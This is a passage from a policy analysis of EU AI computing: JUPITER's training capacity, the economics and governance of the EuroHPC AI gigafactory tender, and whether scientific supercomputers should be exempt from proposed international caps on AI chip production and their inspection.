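Many more models will therefore cross the AI Act's threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission can do this without a new act of parliament, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 2026.

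A model trained on JUPITER could still be capable. Training methods improve every year, so 7.5 × 10^25 operations now produce a considerably better model than they would have in 2023. In a month, JUPITER could perform about as many operations as Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year.

### What a company can obtain

The estimates for JUPITER assume that one developer uses every chip continuously. If EuroHPC JU's limit on the industrial routes applied to each machine separately, companies would get at most 15% of JUPITER, or about 3,600 chips. A single company using that entire share would need 80 days to reach 10^25 operations instead of 12, and normally many companies would split it.

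The scheduler causes further delays. Supercomputing centres usually limit how long one job may run, often to a day or two, so that other users get a turn. A long training run therefore has to be split into a series of jobs, each resuming from the last saved state. If every 24-hour job had to wait 12 hours for free nodes, 60 days of training would take about 90 days. A centre can avoid these waits by reserving nodes for one project, but other users then can't use them.

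Hardware failures matter more as a run gets larger. Suppose each node fails once every five years on average. A failure would then interrupt a run on 900 nodes about every two days, and a run on all 6,000 nodes about every seven hours. If each failure meant losing an hour to repeated work and restarting, the smaller run would lose about 2% of its time and the larger one about 14%. A 90-day run on the whole of JUPITER would therefore be difficult even if the operator allowed it.

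The assumed utilisation of 40% may also be too high for many users. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on the Alps computer, which uses the same type of Nvidia chip as JUPITER. Training Apertus's largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and a little over 6 million GPU-hours, so utilisation was about 29%. At that rate, JUPITER would need 17 days to reach 10^25 operations.

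The same limit on GPU-hours allows very different amounts of training on different machines. Tilde trained its model on LUMI using about 3.6 × 10^23 operations and 1.5 million GPU-hours, an average of 67 trillion operations per second for each GPU. AMD rates the accelerator at 383 trillion, so utilisation was about 17% if Tilde counted each accelerator as one GPU, or 35% if it counted each of the accelerator's two dies as one. On H100s at 40% utilisation, the same training would have taken 250,000 GPU-hours.

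A company also can't use its whole grant on the final model. As Epoch AI points out, developers first run experiments at various sizes, generate training data and train models that they never release. A start-up can avoid some of this work by copying published methods.

If it matched the 29% utilisation of the Apertus run, the largest year-long company project on MareNostrum 5 would perform about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, including any used for experiments. That is less than half the AI Act threshold and about one three-hundredth of the estimate for a leading model of 2026, but enough to train a model several times larger than Tilde's.

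Gigafactories would have far more capacity, but public users would share them with commercial customers. EuroHPC JU asks their operators to provide an undivided block of computing for exceptionally large training runs, though only "on a best-efforts basis". A public body that wanted to train a frontier model there would have to agree the timing with the operator.

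## AI gigafactories and the public purchase of computing time

An AI gigafactory will be a mostly private data centre that sells part of its computing time to public bodies. In the first phase, the EU and the participating states will probably buy only about a tenth of the computing time at a large site. The consortium running the site can sell the rest to companies from Europe and elsewhere, including the American cloud providers that the EU wants to depend on less.

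### How a gigafactory differs from an AI Factory

In Regulation 2026/150, the Council of the European Union defined a gigafactory as a large facility with enough capacity both to develop very large AI models and to run them for many users. The facility combines AI-optimised computing with a data centre, secure cloud access and support services. The definition gives no minimum size, so EuroHPC JU based the tender on the preamble's standard of three to four times the processors of the most powerful AI Factories. Three to four times JUPITER's processors would be 72,000 to 96,000 H100-equivalents. The tender asks for 75,000 or 100,000, depending on the type of site.

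| | AI Factory | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the computer | EuroHPC JU, alone or with the host | A consortium led by industry |
| Financing | EU and participating states | Mostly the consortium, with public bodies as guaranteed customers |
| Customers | Mainly applicants for free time | Mainly paying customers, from inside and outside the EU |
| Purpose | Developing and testing AI models, AI for science | Training, fine-tuning and running very large models |

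An AI Factory can grow into a gigafactory. Under Article 12b of the amended regulation, the EU's earlier support for the factory then counts towards its contribution to the gigafactory, and the private consortium pays for the expansion. A publicly owned computer could therefore become part of an industrial site.

Article 12b gives the EU two ways to support a gigafactory. It can pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time. In an FAQ written before the call, EuroHPC JU expected bidders to choose between the two, but the tender offers only the purchase of time. Public bodies will therefore own none of the chips, either during the contract or after it.

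### Seven sites in two phases

The tender has one lot for four medium sites and another for three large ones. Each site starts small and expands later. The table gives the minimum capacity in H100-equivalents.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Capacity in phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money in phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
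| Additional EU money in phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |
| Power for computing in phase two | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

The first-phase total is about nine times JUPITER's capacity, and the second-phase total is 25 times. Even 600,000 H100-equivalents would be fewer than the roughly 700,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a single data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana.

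The contracts commit the EU only to the first phase. Money for the second depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree. A site that met only the first-phase minimum would be too small to count as a gigafactory by the preamble's standard. At that minimum, a medium site would barely exceed JUPITER's capacity, and a large one would have 1.7 times JUPITER's capacity. Without the second-phase money, the EU could end up with seven fairly large data centres and no gigafactory, unless the consortia expanded at their own expense.

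The power requirement suggests that sites could also become much bigger than the minimum. At a large site, 150 MW works out at 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is roughly what a real H100 needs, including its share of the server and network. Newer chips do far more with the same electricity. AMD's MI455X draws 2.5 kilowatts and counts as 6.8 H100s in the tender. If the other equipment needs half as much power again, 150 MW could run 40,000 of these chips, or 272,000 H100-equivalents. Bidders can ask for a lower power requirement if they justify it.

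The scoring also rewards size. A bidder for a large site earns more points for every additional H100-equivalent up to 70,000 in phase one and 200,000 in phase two. Going from the minimum to those levels adds 10 points out of 100, while price counts for 25. If all seven winners built enough to earn the maximum points for size, they would together have a million H100-equivalents. The EU would then be encouraging companies to buy more accelerators than its own definition requires, which would be hard to reconcile with a production cap.

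### What €400 million buys at a large site

The consortium first raises the money and builds the site. It has up to 18 months after signing the contract to get the first-phase computers running and pass a technical audit. Public payments begin only after that and continue for five years at a price agreed in advance. The consortium therefore carries the risk of delay. In return it gets an anchor customer, a large buyer whose long-term commitment makes banks and investors more willing to finance a new site.

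For a large site in phase one, the EU pays up to €200 million, and the participating states must contribute at least as much. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory needs an investment of at least €4 to 5 billion. The EU's maximum contribution is 4 to 5% of that amount, and an equal contribution from the states would bring the total to €400 million, or 8 to 10%.

The EU's contribution also can't exceed 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, which covers chips, storage, networks, racks, dedicated cooling and software. The building, land, electricity and staff don't count. To receive the full €200 million, a consortium must spend at least €1.18 billion (€200 million / 0.17) on equipment in the first phase.

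A site that met only the minimum of 40,000 H100-equivalents might not qualify for the full EU contribution. It would need about 5,500 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If each cost €100,000, including its share of the network, storage and cooling, the equipment would cost €550 million and the EU could pay at most €94 million. The consortium would have to install more than twice as many chips to qualify for the full amount.

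The ceiling for both phases together looks even harder to reach. The EU could pay €1 billion only if the equipment cost €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for an entire site. Some sites may well cost more than that minimum, but the €5 billion often mentioned as the EU's total contribution is best read as an upper limit.

Payments spread over five years are also worth less to a builder than the same sum paid up front. At an assumed financing cost of 8% a year, five yearly payments of €80 million are worth about €320 million on the day the site opens. In its earlier FAQ, EuroHPC JU planned to raise the purchase amount to compensate for this. The tender applies the 17% limit directly to the purchase cost, which suggests EuroHPC JU dropped the adjustment.

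### From a share of the cost to a share of the hours

The EU and the states can each contribute up to 17% of the equipment cost, or 34% together. Article 12b makes access time proportional to each public contribution, but 34% of the equipment cost won't necessarily buy 34% of the hours, because the price the public bodies pay for each hour also has to cover the building, electricity, staff, software, interest and profit.

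The number of hours depends on the price. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents running continuously would provide 40,000 × 8,760 × 5 = about 1.75 billion H100-equivalent hours over five years.

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Hours for €400 million | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 400 million | 23% |
| €2 | 200 million | 11% |
| €3 | 133 million | 8% |

At €2 an hour, the public would get the equivalent of about 4,600 H100s running continuously. If the consortium built 70,000 H100-equivalents to earn the maximum points for scale, the same number of hours would be only 6.5% of the site's capacity.

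According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, told reporters in November 2026 that the plan had originally provided for 30 to 35% utilisation, but that the tender would give operators at most 10 to 15%. His first figure matches the 34% of equipment cost, and his second fits an hourly price of about €1.50 to €2.30. His disappointment may therefore stem partly from the difference between a share of cost and a share of hours, as well as from any cut in funding.

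Höttges also complained that operators would have to keep 60% of their capacity for the public sector. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a public share that depends on what public bodies buy. He may have been thinking of the mix of services at large sites, where 60% of purchased time is for one type of service.

The public bodies are not buying bare chips. EuroHPC JU sorts the services into three layers:

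- Layer 1 is direct access to the hardware for experts who bring their own software.
- Layer 2 adds a managed environment with the usual tools for building, training and fine-tuning models.
- Layer 3 provides finished models that a public office or small firm can use without AI specialists of its own.

At large sites, 60% of the purchased time initially goes to layers 1 and 2 and 40% to layer 3. At medium sites the split is even. Much of the public time will therefore go to using models that others have already trained.

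For all seven sites, the first phase comes to at least €2 billion if the EU pays its full share and the states match it. At €2 an hour, that would buy a billion hours over five years, or about 22,800 H100-equivalents running continuously, slightly less than the capacity of JUPITER alone. The comparison is a little unfair because the price includes services, but the public purchase is clearly small compared with the sites.

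Public buyers also face a risk in fixing a price for five years, because computing gets cheaper. EuroHPC JU has dealt with this for the second phase by linking most of the price to two indexes:

New price = 0.8 × old price × inflation × cloud prices + 0.2 × old price

"Inflation" is the change in producer prices for electronics and energy. "Cloud prices" is the change in what large providers charge for three leading accelerators, adjusted for performance. If producer prices rose by 5% and cloud prices fell by 40%, the new price would be 0.8 × 1.05 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.704 times the old one, so the public would pay about 30% less.

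### Who may use the rest

The consortium needs other customers for most of its capacity. EuroHPC JU's tender specifications expressly allow hyperscalers and "neoclouds" to act as anchor customers alongside the public bodies. Hyperscalers are cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run very large data centres around the world. Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips.

The site itself is subject to strict rules on European control. A company controlled from within the EU must coordinate the consortium, staff in the EU must run the critical systems, and operating data must stay in the EU. But anchor customers can manage the capacity they rent and sell their own services on it, and those services may fall outside the sovereignty rules. An American cloud company could therefore rent half of a gigafactory and run its usual products there, while a European company controlled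 the building and the underlying machines.

Screening applies even to that half, because the operator must check end users across the whole site, including a hyperscaler's customers. This is more than a data centre landlord would normally check, and it may be difficult. Cloud companies regard their customer lists as confidential, and some customers resell computing to others. The operator would have to negotiate the right to this information as part of the lease, with a tenant it might badly need.

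A Public Governance Body oversees each gigafactory. Its members represent the Commission and the states that help to fund the site. Under Article 12b, the consortium needs the body's approval before it does any of the following:

- sign an access agreement with a foreign organisation that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security
- substantially change the site's ownership, control or finances in a way that affects EU or national interests
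- significantly change the site's strategic purpose.

The body has real power over foreign customers and takeovers, but less over everyday use. It monitors the types of users and the operator's screening, but under the tender it can only suggest improvements to that screening. The approval rules also concern who the user is. Article 12b sets no limit on the size of a training run, so a European company could train an extremely capable model without the body's approval.

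Foreign users must meet the same eligibility conditions as foreign consortium members. The tender's list of countries for consortium members includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The list could change before the sites open.

EuroHPC JU will know much more about the computing time it buys at a gigafactory than about the rest of the computing time there. The operator must send it an audit report and usage data every January, but only for the EU's share. Most projects at a gigafactory will never go through a EuroHPC application, and a private cloud company may hold the best records of a training run.

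### What remains scientific about a gigafactory

Public universities, other public bodies and companies working on EU-funded research can use the EU's share free of charge. Article 12b also reserves computing resources for EU-funded research projects and gives those projects priority in scheduling. If one group of users gets far too little time compared with its demand, EuroHPC JU's Governing Board must correct the imbalance.

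The EU can also hold a competition to award free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Such a project could be useful to research even if a company led it.

But researchers share the public time with start-ups, scale-ups and government offices. If researchers received half the public time at a large site, at €2 an hour, they would use less than 6% of the site's computing time in the first phase. In the second phase, the full €2 billion from the EU and the states would buy about 23% of the hours on 100,000 H100-equivalents over five years. The researchers' half would be about 11%, and reaching it would require both the new EU budget and unusually expensive equipment.

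The machines will also suit some sciences better than others, for example biologists training neural networks better than climate modellers. Climate models need 64-bit arithmetic, and bidders have little reason to pay extra for it because it does not count towards the tender's measure of capacity.

Article 12b also has no equivalent of the 20% ceiling on paid commercial use that applies to the EU's time on EuroHPC supercomputers. A gigafactory is best described as a commercial data centre with some scientific customers, so it would be hard to justify exempting the whole site from a production cap on the grounds that it is a scientific computer.

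### Whether Europe needs sites of this kind

The EU's main argument for gigafactories is that its AI Factories are limited in size. Unless it builds larger machines, European companies and researchers who want to train frontier models will have to rent computing abroad or go without it. The Council also expects regions that can develop these models to attract scientific and industrial talent.

The case for involving private companies is mostly financial. Seven sites at €4 to 5 billion each would cost €28 to 35 billion, far more than the EU's €4.12 billion for EuroHPC JU, which also has to cover supercomputers, AI Factories and quantum technology. When it announced the call, EuroHPC JU said it expected public purchases to help attract more than €20 billion in private investment.

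Most of this money is still uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. The states' matching money would bring the firm public total to about €2 billion. Every accelerator on the tender's list does come from an American company (Nvidia, AMD or Google). EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European chips by the second phase but does not require them. It does expect a European software system within four years of opening.

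*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, makes the more fundamental criticism that the companies with enough demand to make such large sites profitable will probably include the technology companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites the Commission's impact assessment for a proposed cloud and AI law, which found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new data centre capacity in Europe because their contracts let operators recover their investment faster.

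This criticism is persuasive for the first years. A hyperscaler that rents half a site has a strong bargaining position, and the public customer's 10% won't do much to offset it. Still, European control of the site has some value. If the tenant left, or the EU wanted to buy more time in an emergency, the chips would already be in Europe under an operator answerable to European courts. EuroHPC JU also requires a plan with dates for attracting more European customers. Its success will depend partly on the length of the first leases, because a consortium that has promised half its capacity for ten years can't offer it to European start-ups in year five.

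*The AI Gigafactory*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, considers whether Europe should pool demand from research labs and start-ups and use its buying power to serve the public better. It warns that even this could subsidise the companies on which the EU wants to depend less. It also discusses an alternative, a federation of European cloud providers that share capacity and use open-source software. This might suit fine-tuning and inference, which can run at many separate sites, but a very large training run would be harder to spread out.

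Open Future also objects that nobody knows whether Europe will need so much computing in this form. In its view, building the sites in advance would push European AI towards very large models, even if smaller or more specialised ones turned out to be more useful. Another think tank, interface, similarly argues in a policy brief that the Commission has concentrated on supply and paid too little attention to demand. It suggests that securing one or a few anchor customers with very high demand, as American projects have done, could make the sites viable.

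Deutsche Telekom's commercial AI data centre in Munich offers some evidence of European demand. It opened in February 2026 and had sold out by November, Bernhard reports. The company is doubling the number of chips and raising the site's power to 20 MW. Siemens, Daimler Truck and several robotics and software companies use the centre, and a German language model called Soofi is being trained there. Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member responsible, said he could easily fill six or seven more floors. He has an interest in claiming high demand, but the expansion suggests that the company believes the demand exists.

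The Munich site is about as large as a small first-phase gigafactory. For that phase, EuroHPC JU expects a medium site to need 15 to 30 MW and a large one 20 to 50 MW. Enough demand to fill seven such sites is plausible, though they would compete with one another and with existing clouds. Enough demand to fill 930 MW is less plausible. The phased plan therefore reduces the risk that Open Future describes, provided the EU carefully checks how much of the first sites' capacity is in use before it pays to expand them.

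Even experienced operators can be uncertain about gigafactories, as Höttges's position shows. He said that Germany definitely needed one but his own company did not, and that his investors could not finance one on the current terms. Bids were still open when he spoke, so he had reason to press for a better offer.

The plan now calls for fewer chips per site than it did at its launch. In February 2025, von der Leyen announced four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. The tender provides for up to seven sites, but a large one would need only about 14,000 of the latest chips to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer than 6,000 to open. The difference in computing power is smaller, because each new chip is as powerful as several older ones.

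### The bids and the timetable

Interest was high at first. In 2025 the Commission received 76 informal expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 member states. But a firm bid can run to 300 pages and needs evidence about land, power, finance and customers, as well as a host state willing to pay.

Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain supported plans for the largest sites when the call opened, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026). The tender can fund only three of these sites, so at least two of the countries will probably not get one unless some of them combine their plans.

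The known plans were at different stages in the autumn:

- Portugal wants to build at Sines, a port on the Atlantic coast. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC JU would match.
- Spain's bid brings together a state technology company, Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. It was far behind schedule in September, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).
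- Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage company Skeleton plan a gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as described in Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).
- In Germany, the cloud provider Polarise (2026) announced that it intended to bid as part of a consortium, while Deutsche Telekom had not yet made an investment decision in November.

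A plan spread over several countries must meet extra conditions. One site must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents on its own, and each host state must commit money for the site on its territory. If only one site reaches full size, the EU divides its contribution according to the number of accelerators at each site. The Nordic and Baltic consortium therefore needs money from four national budgets if it wants public funding for all four countries.

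The latest delay is also due to national funding. Article 12b requires a state to make its commitment before the call opens, but the FAQ allowed provisional promises from states that had not finished their 2026 budgets. The original deadline for all bids was 12 November 2026, which EuroHPC JU later moved to 3 December. On 5 November, it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures, but kept the 3 December deadline for large sites.

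The FAQ expected states to replace provisional funding promises with firm ones six weeks before bids closed. If that rule still applies, the deadline for the medium sites is 24 December. EuroHPC JU cannot select a site without firm funding from its host state, however well the bid scores. Good bids that are not selected can go on a reserve list for a year, which may be extended by another year.

EuroHPC JU planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. This is still possible for the large sites but looks optimistic for the medium ones, because the experts will not receive those bids until February. If the contracts were signed in June 2027, a site could open as late as December 2028, and the five years of purchases would end in December 2033, when EuroHPC JU's mandate expires. The schedule also has little room for further delay because the first-phase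 money comes from an EU budget that ends in 2027.

As of 5 December 2026, two days after the deadline for large sites, EuroHPC JU had not named the bidders or announced a new award date. It treats bids as confidential and will tell bidders the result before it publishes anything about the awards, so the full list of bidders may not be known for some months.

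## Why a production cap might spare scientific computers

Most proposals to slow AI development by restricting computing would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, or how many chips an owner may run without supervision. They would not directly limit how many chips the world makes. Scientific computers get little attention in these proposals, so anyone who wants to exempt them from a production cap has to work out much of the argument themselves.

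### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed text is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed a ban on using more than an agreed amount of computation to develop AI systems.

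In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors define advanced systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

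| Proposal | What it counts | Limit | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Operations in one training run | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Simulations don't count; the coalition can allow exceptions |
| MIRI draft, Article V | Chips in one place or network | Supervision above 16 H100-equivalents | Covers "every supercomputer" |
| MIRI draft, Article VI | AI chips made each year | Optional, no figure | Room for "approved applications" |
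| Miotti's treaty | Computation used to develop an AI system | To be agreed | Aimed at AI development, not simulation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Operations in training, and dangerous abilities | Pause from 10^25 | No exemption in the sponsors' summary |
| Data centre moratorium | Power and cooling of new sites | Above 20 megawatts | A large supercomputer could meet the test |

Of these, only Article VI of the MIRI draft would cap production. The coalition's executive council could limit the world's yearly output of AI chips, so that no country could build up a large surplus, leave the agreement and race to superintelligence. The limit would leave room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". Scientific simulation would very probably qualify, since Article VIII encourages research in fields such as climate modelling and materials science.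 But Article VIII covers what people may study and does not guarantee them any hardware.

The draft's articles on training, chips and production do not exempt research computers by name. They bring such computers under supervision, because the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is tiny by the standards of a computing centre. Four of JUPITER's roughly 6,000 nodes would reach it. Vega, the Slovenian machine with 240 older Nvidia chips, has about 76 H100-equivalents by the draft's unit, which compares chips by arithmetic speed alone. Even LineShine, the Chinese machine without accelerators, would very likely be covered, because coverage depends on what a cluster can do and not on what its maker calls the chips.

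A European centre would have 120 days to declare such a machine and would then have to accept continuous checks on its use. The centre could run climate simulations of any size, because the draft's training limits apply only to computation that adjusts an AI model's parameters. Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model took about 3.6 × 10^23 operations to train, so the Latvian company, which used a computer in Finland, would have needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training the Swiss model Apertus, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal without special permission.

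Article IV would let the coalition's technical body authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. This is the closest the draft comes to a scientific exemption, but it would depend on the activity, so a university would have no better claim to it than a hospital or a car company.

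The American bill also makes no obvious provision for research computers, and Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill would ban any system with certain "precursor" abilities, including the ability to help design biological weapons. A biology model from a public laboratory might have that ability even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

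According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, the moratorium would cover a site of more than 20 megawatts if the equipment is liquid-cooled or any one rack can draw 20 kilowatts, whatever the company calls the site. The American supercomputer El Capitan is liquid-cooled and draws nearly 30 megawatts, so a new centre for a similar machine would be covered unless another provision excluded it. Another Senate bill, published on the US government's govinfo site, defines a "covered data center" by a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. JUPITER, with a little over 40 exaflops at 8 bits, has less than half that capacity, while a gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably exceed the threshold.

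### The case for limiting production, and the case against

A production cap is attractive because few companies can make the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory. Governments could therefore count chips at the factory, which is much easier than finding them later. A smaller stock of chips would also lengthen what arms-control specialists call breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build whatever is banned after deciding to break the rules.

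MIRI's researchers nevertheless prefer supervision to a halt in production, because AI chips have large benefits when used to run existing models. They would stop production only at factories that inspectors could not monitor, and they consider a general ban on new AI chips a fallback if tracking proved impossible.

Opponents of any cap can point out that it would leave every existing chip in use. Training methods are also improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, after three years, an unchanged stock of chips could do work that would take 27 times as many chips today. A cap on hardware would therefore delay dangerous models without preventing them, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms.

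A production cap would certainly raise chip prices right away, slowing useful applications along with harmful ones, to prevent a danger that is disputed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the Sanders bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection applies even more strongly to a production cap, which would restrict chips before anyone had decided what to run on them.

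Countries that stay out of a cap are another problem. China has its own emerging chip industry, and President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and intended to keep America's lead. The Sanders bill calls for much less international cooperation than a worldwide cap would, yet *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it faces long odds in Congress.

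Supporters reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify heavy costs, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear power over far smaller risks. This argument depends heavily on the 10% estimate, since someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to accept a cap, with or without an exemption for science.

### Outside the cap or inside it

Someone who does accept a cap still has to decide how science would get its chips. An exemption outside the cap adds chips to the world total, while a quota inside it only divides the total. The difference grows with time. Take again a cap of one million accelerators a year, and suppose that scientific centres buy 50,000 in the first year and increase their purchases by half each year after that:

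- If science is outside the cap, centres buy about 659,000 accelerators over five years. The world makes 5.66 million instead of 5 million, or 13% more than the cap suggests.
- If science has a fixed quota of 50,000 a year inside the cap, centres get 250,000 over five years, everyone else gets 4.75 million, and the total stays at 5 million.

The exemption is simpler to negotiate than a quota because governments don't have to agree how many chips science needs or how to split them between countries, but it depends entirely on how a scientific computer is defined. A mistake in that definition does less damage under a quota, but a quota set too low could hold back climate research for years. Dividing the quota according to past research spending would also favour countries that already have large machines.

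A quota also gives more people a reason to catch cheating. If France obtained scientific chips for a commercial data centre, German and Spanish researchers would get fewer and would probably complain. If scientific chips were instead exempt from the cap, the French site would not reduce their supply. Their own governments might even prefer to keep quiet so they could do the same.

Exempting science only up to a ceiling is equivalent to giving it a quota within a larger cap. A cap of one million chips with up to 50,000 exempt chips on top is the same as a cap of 1,050,000 with a quota of 50,000 inside it. The world total is limited only if the supply to science has a ceiling. Article VI of the MIRI draft implies that it would, because the coalition would limit total production and leave room for approved uses within that limit.

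### Four premises for sparing science

An argument for treating research machines more generously than commercial ones needs four premises:

1. Research machines take few of the world's AI chips.
2. They do not train frontier models.
3. Their work benefits the public.
4. Outsiders can watch what public operators do with them.

If these claims hold, exempting scientific computers would weaken the cap only slightly and would preserve something valuable. The European programme offers some support for each claim, though several are becoming less true.

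Europe's research machines use few chips. The accelerators Axner counted in January 2026 total about 57,000, including those about to enter service. If each matched an H100, the whole network would have about 8% of the capacity of the Indiana data centre that Anthropic and Amazon use.

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not just on their share of the world's stock, and the same reasoning applies to exempt chips. JUPITER needs about 12 days to perform 10^25 operations, however many accelerators exist elsewhere. Exempt chips could still be monitored, or a quota could keep their number small. Without a quota, whether research machines take few chips depends heavily on what counts as research. The seven planned gigafactories would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, around ten times as many as the existing network.

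The claim about frontier models also fits the record. The finished models that companies have developed on EuroHPC machines have at most 34 billion parameters. Even 90 days on the whole of JUPITER would provide only about a seventeenth of the operations estimated for a leading model of 2026.

But that gap exists in a world without a cap, where commercial sites grow quickly. A cap would slow them down, while exempt research machines could keep growing. Better methods would also help. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, JUPITER could make up a factor of 17 in a little over two and a half years without new chips. It could then train a model as capable as the leading model of 2026, which might be close to the frontier under a strict cap but would be outdated without one.

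EuroHPC's access rules offer some protection, since no company can book all of JUPITER for three months. But the rules exist to share time fairly, and the EU could change them if it wanted a European frontier model badly enough. It already wants one, and is giving the EUROPA consortium time on these same machines to build it. The premise that public machines will stay behind the frontier therefore reflects their record so far, not the EU's plans for them. A limit on the size of training runs, alongside the production cap, would be a safer basis for an exemption.

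The public benefit is easiest to see in conventional simulation. A detailed climate model helps many people who will never pay for it, so companies have little reason to finance one. Scientists would be among the first to lose access to chips in a shortage, because an AI company with large revenues can outbid a research council with a fixed budget. If accelerators make up half the cost of a supercomputer and a cap doubled their price, the same budget would buy a machine only two thirds as large. Protecting research from being priced out is probably the best reason for a quota.

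One objection is that commercial AI also benefits the public. A company's model for diagnosing cancer may save more lives than a university's study of turbulence, so it is hard to justify giving chips to the university but not the company. The usual reply is that the company can recover the higher price from its customers. That works for a profitable product but less well for a small firm with a good idea, which is roughly why EuroHPC gives start-ups free computing time.

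A more awkward objection is that AI research is also science. Scientists can use EuroHPC time to develop large language models, as the universities in OpenEuroLLM do. Article VIII of the MIRI draft encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery, but restricts new training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. An exemption for every computer that does science would protect both kinds of research. The benefit to the public is therefore a strong reason to protect certain kinds of work, but a weaker one to protect every machine in a research centre.

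### Whether public machines are easier to watch

An inspector at a EuroHPC centre could start with its project applications, job records and final reports. Private clouds also keep usage and billing records, and Scher and colleagues note that they commonly do light monitoring of customers' workloads. But a cloud company has no need to ask why a customer wants 5,000 accelerators, and it usually keeps its customer list secret. Public machines with logged use may therefore be easier to inspect than private ones, even though they often have many more projects.

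Article VII of the MIRI draft lists methods that would suit such a centre. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and compare the results with the operator's declared workloads. They could also rerun some of the declared jobs with the same program and data to see whether the output and computing time matched the declaration. A centre that already keeps job records could prepare for these reruns at modest cost, though users would have to store their code and data for longer.

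The same article would allow inspectors to restrict the numerical precision of a chip's arithmetic. JUPITER's peak speed is nearly 20 times lower at 64 bits than at 16, so if its chips could compute only at 64 bits, a training run of 10^25 operations would take almost eight months instead of 12 days. The restriction would hardly affect many climate modellers, but the machine would lose most of its value for biologists who train neural networks. Nobody has yet shown that such a lock could withstand a determined owner's attempts to bypass it.

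European sites often house several kinds of computing together, which would make inspection harder. Under Article V, countries should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other large computers. Scher and colleagues at MIRI take this idea from START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Because space rockets and long-range missiles are similar, the treaty made them easier to tell apart by banning missiles from being based at space-launch sites. An AI Factory may be a partition of a research supercomputer, which is the kind of mixing Article V discourages. The researchers concede that separating the hardware might cause more trouble than inspecting a mixed site.

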